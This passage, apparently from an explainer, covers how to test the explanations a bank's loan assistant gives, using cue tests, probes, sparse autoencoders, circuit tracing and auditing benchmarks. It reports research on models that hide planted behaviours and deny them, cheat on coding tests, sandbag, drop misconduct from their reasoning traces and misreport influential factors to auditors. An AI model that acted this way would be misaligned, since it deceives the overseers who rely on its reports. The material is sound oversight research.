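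The effect of further training depends on what it rewards. Most reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. In Anthropic's study, this training at first made an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclose hints more often, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In its November research, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the traces. Such pressure is a known danger because a model penalized for writing about misconduct may continue the misconduct and stop writing about it.

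Training can also improve traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

H stands for uncertainty. If the loan assistant refers half of all applications, a reader who hasn't seen the trace has one bit of uncertainty about the recommendation, and a trace that always lets the reader predict it removes that uncertainty. The training improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses in other models.

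A trace can predict "refer" perfectly while citing only the debt ratio, so the bank still needs to run cue tests on a model trained this way. It helps to test before and after each stage of training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* shows how, by running hint tests on math, code, science and general questions at successive steps of reinforcement learning and tracking g-mean² alongside the model's performance.

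### What a pass or a fail proves

In the table, a fail means the trace omitted the cue, the answer didn't depend on the trace, rewording the trace lowered accuracy, or the monitor scored poorly.

| Test | What a fail shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a cue that changes the answer | The trace omits a real influence | Whether it mentions influences nobody planted |
| Shorten the trace | The model could reach this answer without the missing text | Whether something unmentioned shaped the text that mattered |
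| Reword the trace | The exact wording probably mattered in a way readers can't see, if the new version kept the meaning | Whether the trace is complete |
| Have a monitor answer a question from the trace | This monitor can't reliably detect this property | Other properties, other monitors and other reasoning settings |

A failed cue test is the most conclusive of these results, and good scores on the other tests don't offset it. The same is true when testing the reasons a model gives after it answers.

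A pass supports only a limited claim, and a smaller sample makes that claim weaker. Suppose the line about the mosque changes the recommendation in 60 applications, and all 60 traces list it as a reason for the recommendation. The true omission rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. With only ten such applications and no omissions, it could be as high as 26%.

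## Testing explanations drawn from inside the model

If the loan assistant reaches the answer "refer" before it writes anything, its reasoning trace may reveal nothing about how it reached that answer. Someone with the model's weights can instead look for the cause in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token and that later layers use.

Four kinds of tool read a model's activations: probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing, and language models trained to describe activations in words. Their findings can be wrong, just as the model's written reasons can. A tester checks a finding by altering the activations partway through the model's run, letting the model finish, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

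### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for religion, the bank would run the model on applications that mention the applicant's religion and on others that don't, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe would then score how closely the model's activations on a new application resemble those from the first group.

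The simplest version, difference-in-means, needs only two averages:

w = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

The score is the sum of the new activations, each multiplied by the matching number in w. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for applications that mention religion and (1, 1) for the rest. Then w is (2, 0). An application with activations (2.8, 0.5) scores 5.6, and one with (0.9, 0.7) scores 1.8.

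A high score shows that information about religion is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. The model may encode the mosque, like the applicant's street name, without any effect on the recommendation. To test this, the tester subtracts w from the activations and lets the model finish. If "refer" becomes "approve" in most runs, the information about religion probably affected the recommendation. The tester also subtracts a random list of numbers of the same overall size for comparison, because any large change to the activations could alter the answer.

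### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts for which the tester has labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It converts the activations at one layer into a much longer list of features, often tens of thousands, and keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. It then rebuilds the original activations from the few features that remain. Training minimizes

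‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

where x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and λ sets how heavily the training penalizes active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then match one recognizable concept. Usually a language model names the features after reading the passages that activate them most.

To check a feature named "religion", the tester sets it to zero, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the model. Rebuilding always loses part of the original activations, so *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds that part back, leaving the chosen feature as the only change.

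A feature's name may not match what it responds to. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, mostly using a model with two billion parameters. For one measure, a language model is given only a feature's description and predicts which of 14 passages activate it. Another tests for "absorption", where a specific feature responds in place of a general one for some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with S may respond to only 95% of them because other features respond to the rest.

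Absorption could mislead the bank. A "religion" feature might respond to churches and temples but not to mosques, if the SAE had a separate feature for mosques. A tester who switched off "religion" would see no change in "refer" and wrongly conclude that religion made no difference.

The SAEBench measure closest to the bank's problem starts with a classifier that has learned to predict people's professions partly from their gender. The tester sets a small number of gender features, typically 20, to zero and checks whether the classifier gets better at predicting professions. The Matryoshka SAE, a design that learns broad and narrow concepts together, did far better than the other designs on this test, but its advantage disappeared on a smaller model, Pythia-160M.

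An SAE can rebuild activations accurately without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### Cases where simpler methods win

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. The detection score is the chance that a method scores a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, each method tried to make the model write about the concept, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.

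| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Trained probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A tester who finds a concept with a probe therefore has to check separately whether that concept affects the output.

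Word counts did well in this comparison even though they use nothing from inside the model. This was partly because a language model had written the test passages, and its writing habits revealed which ones contained the concept. If a vendor reports that a probe detects religion with a score of 0.94, the assessor should ask what word counts score on the same applications.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. SAEs did worse than ordinary probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

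Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, replied that such evaluations mostly use well-defined tasks, clean labels and test data similar to the training data, and so may understate how useful SAEs are in messier real settings. DeepMind deliberately tested unfamiliar prompts, so the objection about similar data is weak against its work. The objection about clean labels is stronger, because a bank may have few reliable labels for the influences it wants to find. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by researchers who had also reported negative results, says future SAEs may prove useful but warns against treating that possibility as evidence for current ones.

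Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted AxBench. They blamed poor feature names for much of the problem and renamed features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. On several forums, the renamed features steered a Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

The method kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags from each set of posts. These matches are enough to show that some SAE features have the effects their names suggest. But an auditor needs a feature for a particular concept, such as religion, and that feature may not be among the best matches.

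### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing looks for the path information takes through the model to the answer. The tester supplies pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an application with and without the line about the mosque. Software then returns a circuit, a set of connected model components that seem to produce the difference in the answers.

To check the circuit, the tester runs the original application but replaces all activity outside the circuit with activity recorded from the altered application. If the circuit is right, the answer should hardly change. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study models' internal workings, score this as

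f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how far the model scores the original prompt's answer above the altered prompt's answer, and "nothing" means that the tester replaced all the activity. Suppose the full model scores "refer" 5 points above "approve". With everything replaced, it scores "approve" 3 points above "refer", so m(nothing) is −3. A circuit with 2% of the connections scores "refer" 4.2 points above "approve". Then f is 7.2 / 8 = 0.90, so the circuit accounts for 90% of the difference.

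A circuit containing the whole model would always score 1, so MIB tests circuits of ten sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections, and averages how far their scores (f) are from 1. For arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, the best methods had an average distance of 0.00, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. For the harder of two sets of school science questions, the figures were 0.18 and 0.74.

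Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a circuit they already knew. The best method scored 0.81 at identifying the circuit's connections, where random guessing would score 0.5. A method that measures each connection's effect separately scored 0.28. That method had fewer examples to work with, but it can also miss effects that connections have only in combination. Nobody knows the loan assistant's true circuit, so the bank could not run this check.

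An accurate circuit lists the components involved, but someone still has to work out what they do. A second part of MIB tests these interpretations. For example, when people add 17 and 25, they carry a one. A researcher might propose that certain activations in the model store this carried digit. To test this, the researcher replaces those activations with the corresponding activations from 30 + 47, which requires no carrying. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

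With the best method, this prediction held in an average of 54% of cases across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry digits, or may store the information in a form the methods can't find. An explanation that assumes a model adds the way people do could therefore sound right but be false.

The methods did better at finding where Llama stores the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of the concept, averaged 77%, compared with 66% for selecting from the model's ordinary activations and 58% for selecting from SAE features. Across the whole benchmark, SAE features were no better than ordinary activations.

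*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later improvements on MIB, for example from combining several circuit-finding methods and dropping components whose effects were unstable. However, MIB tests interpretations only on questions that the model answers correctly. Auditors often want to explain the model's wrong answers, and many loan decisions have no agreed correct answer.

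### Descriptions in words, and the search for planted flaws

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The tester could give it the loan assistant's activations from the covering letter, ask what they represent, and get an answer in ordinary sentences. This is much easier to use than a list of features, but the answer may be fluent and wrong, like any self-explanation. If the answer mentions religion, the tester should check the claim by changing the application or the activations.

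Researchers can measure whether such tools help an auditor by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit faults in how training rewarded it. Semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good baseline in that experiment, which weakens the teams' success as evidence for SAEs. In another 2025 experiment, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

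Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. For each of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, they trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in total. Two of the four versions learned the behavior from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit to the behavior, using a stronger method for half of them.

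The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the model under test then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

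Internal access helped with some models and hurt with others. Among models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the most useful tools, while SAEs gave little benefit overall. With the stronger training against confessing, the internal tools lowered success by three to four percentage points on average.

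One tool altered activations to make the models more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. An altered model's confession therefore needs the same checking as any other explanation.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to reach the right answer even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returned the answers needed to pass the tests. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

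These experiments may make auditing look easier than it is. Training a model narrowly on one behavior can leave clear traces in its activations, and a flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave fainter ones. All the main results also come from a single base model.

### Testing safety is different from testing explainability

One of the AuditBench investigations shows how internal evidence can help with a safety assessment. The planted behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Using only chat, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs on a model that had learned it from documents.

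With an SAE, the agent saw active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. It asked the model about AI policy, followed up on the answers, and found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular. The agent identified the behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with a tool that needed no internal access.

The SAE features served as a lead, but the evidence for the flaw came from the model's answers. Nobody had to establish that the features caused any particular answer or that their names were accurate, so the audit could have succeeded even if one of the names had been wrong. In the cheating case, the audit failed even though the features were relevant. Success at finding flaws is therefore a poor measure of whether explanations are correct.

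An explainability test must check a specific explanation, such as "the model recommended 'refer' because of the debt ratio". A tester could alter the activations related to debt and to religion separately and compare the effects on the recommendation. If only the change to religion turns "refer" into "approve", the explanation is wrong.

If a vendor says it used interpretability in its safety tests, that can be good evidence that it looked hard for dangerous behavior. It doesn't show that anyone can explain the recommendation an applicant received.

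### Why general test kits leave these tools out

People who rent a commercial model can't read or alter its activations, apart from a few outside assessors with special agreements. A test kit that must work with any model therefore can't depend on tools that need this access. This is a more practical obstacle than the one AI Verify cites, which is that the field is immature.

A bank that runs an open model has the necessary access but may lack a suitable SAE. Wu and colleagues chose their models partly because SAEs already existed for them, but for the smaller model they had to use SAEs trained on the version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Training an SAE takes a lot of data. Karvonen and colleagues used 500 million tokens for each of theirs, and their full set of tests takes one to two hours per SAE on a single graphics card, after a similar amount of preparation time.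 Those figures are for a model with only two billion parameters. In MIB, some of the more exact methods for finding circuits were too slow or needed too much memory for models of two to eight billion parameters.

Expert labor adds to the cost. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of SAEs and activation oracles too long and noisy for their agent, so they built several stages of filtering and refined them by trial and error. Someone also has to choose the layer, the concepts and the size of each change to the activations, and a poor choice can hide a real effect.

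The work may also need to be repeated for each model. The Matryoshka SAE had an advantage on one model but not on another, and in AuditBench a different training method was enough to make helpful tools harmful. A feature number or a probe from one model has no fixed meaning in another, so a kit can't ship with a ready-made "religion detector". The kit could supply the procedure for building one, but the bank would have to rebuild the probe whenever the vendor updated the model.

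For a bank with the weights, a difference-in-means probe is the easiest method to start with. Wu and colleagues built theirs from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Deleting the line about the mosque is still the simpler test when the application states the applicant's religion outright. A probe is more useful when the only clues are scattered across her name, school and neighborhood, leaving no single line to delete. The bank could subtract the probe's direction from the model's activations on 200 such applications, repeat the test with a random direction as a control, and count how many recommendations change in each case.

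## Checking that auditors can use the explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still be useless to its reader. A loan officer with ten minutes for a file would get nothing from 120,000 attribution scores, even if all of them were accurate. Simpler formats can fail too. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts about the EU's AI Act, and one of them called tools like SHAP "too technical for most end-users". A tester has to watch readers use an explanation to find out whether it helps them.

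### Giving auditors a task

Three kinds of task would suit the loan assistant:

- Find the fault. The tester plants an error, such as a rent payment that the assistant has counted as income, and asks the auditor what went wrong.
- Predict the next decision. As in the tests of self-explanations, the auditor predicts what the assistant will recommend after one line changes.
- Judge whether the assistant broke a rule, such as the bank's 40% debt limit.

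The tester needs cases whose right answers are already known. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) shows how to prepare them. The study took projects produced by AI systems that do scientific research, altered the code so that test data leaked into the training data, and changed the logs to match. It then compared how well an auditor detected the fault when given only the project's finished paper and when also given the logs and code. The auditor was a language model, but the same design works with people.

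The bank would randomly divide its auditors into two groups and show both the assistant's recommendations, but show only one group the explanations. If the other group didn't see the recommendations either, the test couldn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recommendations. Alternatively, each auditor can review some files with explanations and others without. This design needs fewer people, but the tester should vary the order because people improve with practice. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) used a similar design, in which 71 students audited generative AI for 12 minutes with help from AI agents and 12 minutes without.

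The tester should score faulty and sound recommendations separately and record time and confidence. In these invented results, each auditor judged ten recommendations of each kind:

| Average result | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations rejected | 6.0 of 10 | 4.5 of 10 |
| Sound recommendations accepted | 7.5 of 10 | 9.5 of 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 67.5% | 70% |
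| Confidence in own judgments | 70% | 88% |
| Time per file | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |

The bank should reject these explanations. It employs auditors to find faults, and they missed more faults with the explanations than without them. Their confidence also exceeded their accuracy by 18 percentage points instead of 2.5. A vendor could still truthfully say that the explanations made auditors faster and more accurate.

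### Why satisfaction ratings are a poor measure

Asking people whether they like an explanation takes much less work than setting them a task. Dhaini and colleagues had 20 people rate their attribution toolkit, EvalxNLP, and the average scores were above 3 out of 5 on every criterion. Participants with less experience of language technology gave higher ratings than the experts on most criteria. These scores suggest that people found the toolkit easy to use, but not that it helped anyone catch a model's mistake.

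Explanations can make an AI model's help seem more useful without improving people's performance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people judge, with help from an AI model, whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Of the participants who saw explanations prepared by an expert, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. The explanations did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

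Testers interested in trust should therefore measure it separately from behavior. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, recorded both how much participants trusted the system and how often they chose to use its predictions.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people, who could improve simply by copying it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%.

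Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their experiments, with 1,626 participants, covered beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights of the most influential words reached 88%.

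That small difference combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot and participants learned to rely on it less.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with explanations written by language models. The researchers asked 301 people to read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. They measured the chance that a participant gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored about 0.6, while the models' internal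 confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." For one of the models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A bank that instructs its assistant to give longer explanations may therefore make its loan officers trust the assistant more without helping them notice bad recommendations.

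Professional knowledge does not necessarily protect people from this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognize the bias. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found that when an AI agent justified departing from a fraud classifier's result, its coherent rationale produced misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgment.

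### What set the helpful explanations apart

In one recent experiment, people did much better when the AI gave arguments for and against several answers instead of arguments for only one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and chose which law each post broke. One group worked unaided, another saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against the candidate laws, with none preselected.

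When the AI was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single rationale chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides, even though the researchers gave the wrong law the stronger supporting arguments. When the AI was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw arguments on both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision instead of 204.

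The advantage was smaller when the AI's suggestion was plainly irrelevant, since people given a single rationale often noticed that too. The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the arguments or the lack of a preselected answer helped. Neither kind of assistance improved the reasons participants wrote in their own reports.

The bank could try having its assistant list the evidence for approving and for referring an application before it shows a recommendation. This might help an officer catch a misread bank statement, but both lists could still leave out the line about the mosque.

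Explanations that accurately express the model's uncertainty can also help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching each explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, although their own answers were no more accurate.

Explanations also help more when they tell readers something they couldn't easily work out. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge whether a model's answers to competition math problems were correct. The model's justifications didn't help the students, who were right 83.6% of the time without them and 80.9% with them, probably because they could already check the answers themselves. Language models told to judge immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justifications. By the same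 logic, a loan officer would probably benefit more from a pointer to the bank statement behind the 41% than from a paragraph about why high debt is risky.

### Auditors who distrust AI

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, who may not behave like professional auditors. Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice because it comes from AI. Yamoah (2026) reports that experienced auditors can react badly to AI-supported advice, and suggests they see it as a threat to their professional identity.

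In the study Gies Business (2026) describes, some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. They then worked through an audit case in which the researchers described some of the information as relying more heavily on AI. A bank testing explanations on its own auditors should therefore count both the sound recommendations they reject and the faulty ones they accept, and include junior and senior staff.

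### Using a language model as the judge

Because human studies are slow, many developers have a language model judge explanations instead. How well such judges agree with people depends heavily on the task and setup. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.50 when the judge models saw the justifications. Without them, it was 0.48 if the judges could reason first and 0.07 if they had to answer immediately. A kappa of 0.5 usually counts as moderate agreement, although Zhu and colleagues call it high. Their comparison covered only 40 math problems.

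Wang and colleagues found much worse agreement between judge models and human raters when they asked how trustworthy and coherent explanations were. The judge models mostly agreed with one another, but their agreement with the human raters was weak, occasionally negative and never statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the differences in quality were subtle and that the judge models relied on surface features such as fluency and length. When a vendor reports that three judge models gave the same verdict, the models may therefore agree only because they share a bias.

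Zhu and colleagues propose a score for whether justifications help readers catch errors:

balanced verifiability = ¼ (a + b + c + d)

Each letter is the share of answers in one group that readers judge correctly after seeing the justification. The groups are based on readers' judgments before they saw it, and consist of wrong answers they accepted (a), wrong answers they rejected (b), right answers they rejected (c) and right answers they accepted (d). If a, b, c and d are 0.20, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.98, the score is 0.67. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

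Using judge models as the readers, the researchers found that more accurate models tended to score lower on this measure. One small model, Tulu 3.1, got worse after training on people's choices between pairs of responses. Its score on school math problems fell from 0.717 to 0.602, possibly because more fluent text hid the signs of a mistake.

A developer who trains a model to satisfy a judge may get more plausible explanations instead of more faithful ones. It is safer to ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether an explanation mentions religion, and have a person check a sample of its answers. The tester can then combine those answers with the results of changing the application.

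### When the party explaining is the party being audited

Auditors often depend on the bank and the vendor for explanations, but the bank has an interest in how its refusals look and the vendor in how its model looks. Several experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed feared that vague legal requirements would lead companies to produce superficial explanations just to comply. A developer can also make a model's explanations misleading without changing its decisions.

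Developers acting in good faith can also produce poor explanations. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which developers struggled to design meaningful explanations for end users, a task they are rarely trained for.

People who benefit from a decision may also prefer not to know the reasons for it. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made lending decisions using an AI model's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the model penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximizing recommendations. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these appeared purely financial or the experiment hid the borrowers'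 demographics.

Loan officers whose pay depends on repayment may likewise leave an explanation panel closed. The bank should check its logs for how often the officers open it. It should also have someone whose pay doesn't depend on the loans review the explanations.

### How the audit rule affects what models report

An auditor who can't check every claim might start with the factors that an explanation calls important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach rewards leaving factors out of the explanation.

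In this setup, a model answers a question and rates how much each factor in the input influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces some of the factors, three times each, and measures each one's influence by how often the answer changes. For each factor checked, the model loses points equal to the squared difference between its rating and the measured influence.

Suppose changing an applicant's postcode alters the loan assistant's recommendation half the time, so its true influence is 0.5. An auditor who tries three replacement postcodes can only measure an influence of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an honest rating of 0.5 loses an average of 0.083 points per check. If the auditor uses the ratings to choose which factors to check, a factor rated 0 goes unchecked and loses nothing. If the auditor may check any factor regardless of its rating, a rating of 0 loses an average of 0.333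 points per check, so the honest rating scores better.

Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly calculating agent would report, using measurements from 4,000 answers by real models.

| How the auditor chooses factors to check | Truthful ratings | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their ratings | 63.1% | Rates influential factors as 0 |
| In proportion to their ratings, with a bonus for each reported factor checked | 36.5% | Overrates factors with no influence |
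| Independently of their ratings | 100% | None |
| 10% of checks spread over all factors, the rest in proportion to ratings | About 98% | Few errors of any kind |

The 63.1% for the first rule is less reassuring than it looks, because the other figures imply that the agent was truthful only about factors that had no influence and hid all the others.

The researchers then tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models. When given a table of the expected rewards, the models almost always chose to hide factors under the first rule and to report truthfully when the checks were independent of the ratings. Without the table, they were much less likely to find the best strategy. Current models therefore may not exploit a weak audit rule on their own, but a vendor that knows which claims an auditor will check could easily do so.

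Models can misreport influences without any such incentive. One test question described Helen failing the math part of an interview and John excelling at it, then asked who was good at math. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose John and gave gender a rating of 0, although its answer changed when the researchers changed gender. An auditor who checked only highly rated factors would have missed this. But if the change swapped the two names, the correct answer changed too, so the example may not show bias. When the bank tests for discrimination, its changes must not alter the correct recommendation.

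The method also changes one factor at a time, so it can miss factors that matter only in combination. Its estimates for individual factors shifted noticeably when the researchers reworded the replacements, but the comparison between audit rules held up when they grouped the factors differently.

These results mean that the loan assistant's auditor should test both the debt ratio, which the written reasons mention, and factors they leave out. Reserving 10% of the checks was enough to make honesty the better strategy in the researchers' game, but it may not be enough to find a hidden influence. With 50 checks and 20 factors, the five reserved checks would cover at most a quarter of the factors. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more of the reserved checks to factors that are critical to safety or that models often underreport. A bank should test every characteristic protected by discrimination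 law, likely substitutes such as postcode, and a random selection of the remaining factors.

### Safeguards to require

The auditor should choose the cases, drawing some at random from the bank's full logs and writing others. The bank and the vendor should hand over their explanations before they learn which claims the auditor will test. Auditors should also design at least some of the tests. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of auditors who had developed a data-based fraud test said a warning sign called for more work, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the test.

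The contract should allow repeated runs on a fixed version of the model. The auditor should set the number of runs beforehand and report all of them, because a vendor who can run an application 20 times and submit one result can choose the most flattering explanation.

Finally, the auditor should test explanations against the model's behavior instead of questioning the model about them. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns that when professionals try to check a model's output, the model may counter with arguments for accepting it. If the loan assistant responds that religion played no part in a refusal, the auditor should delete the line about the mosque and run the application another 20 times.

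## Running explainability, fairness, robustness and safety tests together

A bank that tests its loan assistant for fairness already collects most of the answers it needs to test the assistant's explanations. It can use the same runs for both tests if it scores the written reasons as well as the recommendations. Running each loan application two more times lets it test robustness too.

### Which bias test can also test explanations

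IMDA's Starter Kit describes two ways to test for bias in decisions. One, parity testing, compares how often, and in what way, a system is wrong about different groups, so it needs a correct outcome for every case. Suppose a panel of experienced officers would approve 60 applicants from a religious minority and 140 others, and the assistant approves 45 of the 60 and 126 of the 140. The assistant's true positive rate, the share of deserving applicants it approves, is 75% for the minority and 90% for the rest. IMDA lists ten measures of this kind and warns that no system can do well on all of them at once. The true positive rate suits a bank that mainly wants to avoid turning away good applicants.

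Perturbation testing changes one attribute that should not affect the decision and measures how often the decision changes, which IMDA calls the decision-flip rate. The test can be run without knowing the correct outcomes. IMDA recommends also changing combinations of attributes and indirect cues, such as a mention of caring for children.

Perturbation testing is much better suited than parity testing to checking explanations. A parity test compares different people, whose incomes and debts also differ, so a gap between groups does not show what decided any one application. A perturbation test changes a single line of one application. If the recommendation flips, the tester knows that line made a difference and can check whether the model's stated reason mentions it.

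IMDA already suggests reading the explanation when the decision stays the same. For example, a hiring tool might still recommend a candidate after the tester changes the gender on the CV to female, but now explain that women are naturally suited to the role. When the decision flips, the bank also needs to check whether the explanation mentions the changed attribute.

### 400 pairs of loan applications

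The bank takes 400 past applications and writes two versions of each. The covering letter mentions volunteering at a gardening club in one version and at a mosque in the other, and everything else is identical. In these invented results, 40 pairs get different recommendations, a flip rate of 10% (95% interval about 7% to 13%). In 36 of the 40, the assistant approves the gardening club version and refers the mosque version. In the other four it does the reverse.

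Some of these flips are noise. When the bank reruns the 400 gardening club versions unchanged, 8 get a different recommendation, so about 8 of the 40 flips would probably have happened anyway. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used in their loan experiment, checks whether more flips go in one direction than chance would explain:

χ² = (36 − 4)² / (36 + 4) = 25.6

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one above 25.6 less than once in a million. A bank that tests 20 attributes should divide the 5% limit by 20, because otherwise it should expect about one harmless attribute to look influential by chance. A value of 25.6 would still be significant by a wide margin under the stricter 0.25% limit.

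The tester then reads the 40 reasons the assistant wrote for the mosque versions of the flipped pairs. Six mention the mosque, a disclosure rate of 15% (about 7% to 29%). If none of those six comes from a chance flip, the rate among real flips is about 6 in 32, or 19%. Two of the six mention the mosque only to say it played no part, and the tester should count these separately.

Scoring the 360 pairs that did not flip is also worthwhile, since the answers already exist. If 54 of those reasons mention the mosque, the rate is 15%, the same as for the pairs that flipped, so a mention does not indicate whether the mosque mattered.

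### A fairer model leaves fewer explanations to test

The disclosure rate is calculated only from the flipped pairs. If the bank rewrites its instructions to the assistant and only 10 of the 400 pairs now flip, about eight of those are probably noise, which leaves perhaps two real cases. The assistant has become much fairer, but two cases are too few for the bank to tell how honestly the assistant explains itself. Adding more pairs would help only slowly, because at the new rate the bank would need 1,600 pairs to get 40 flips, and about 32 of them would be noise.

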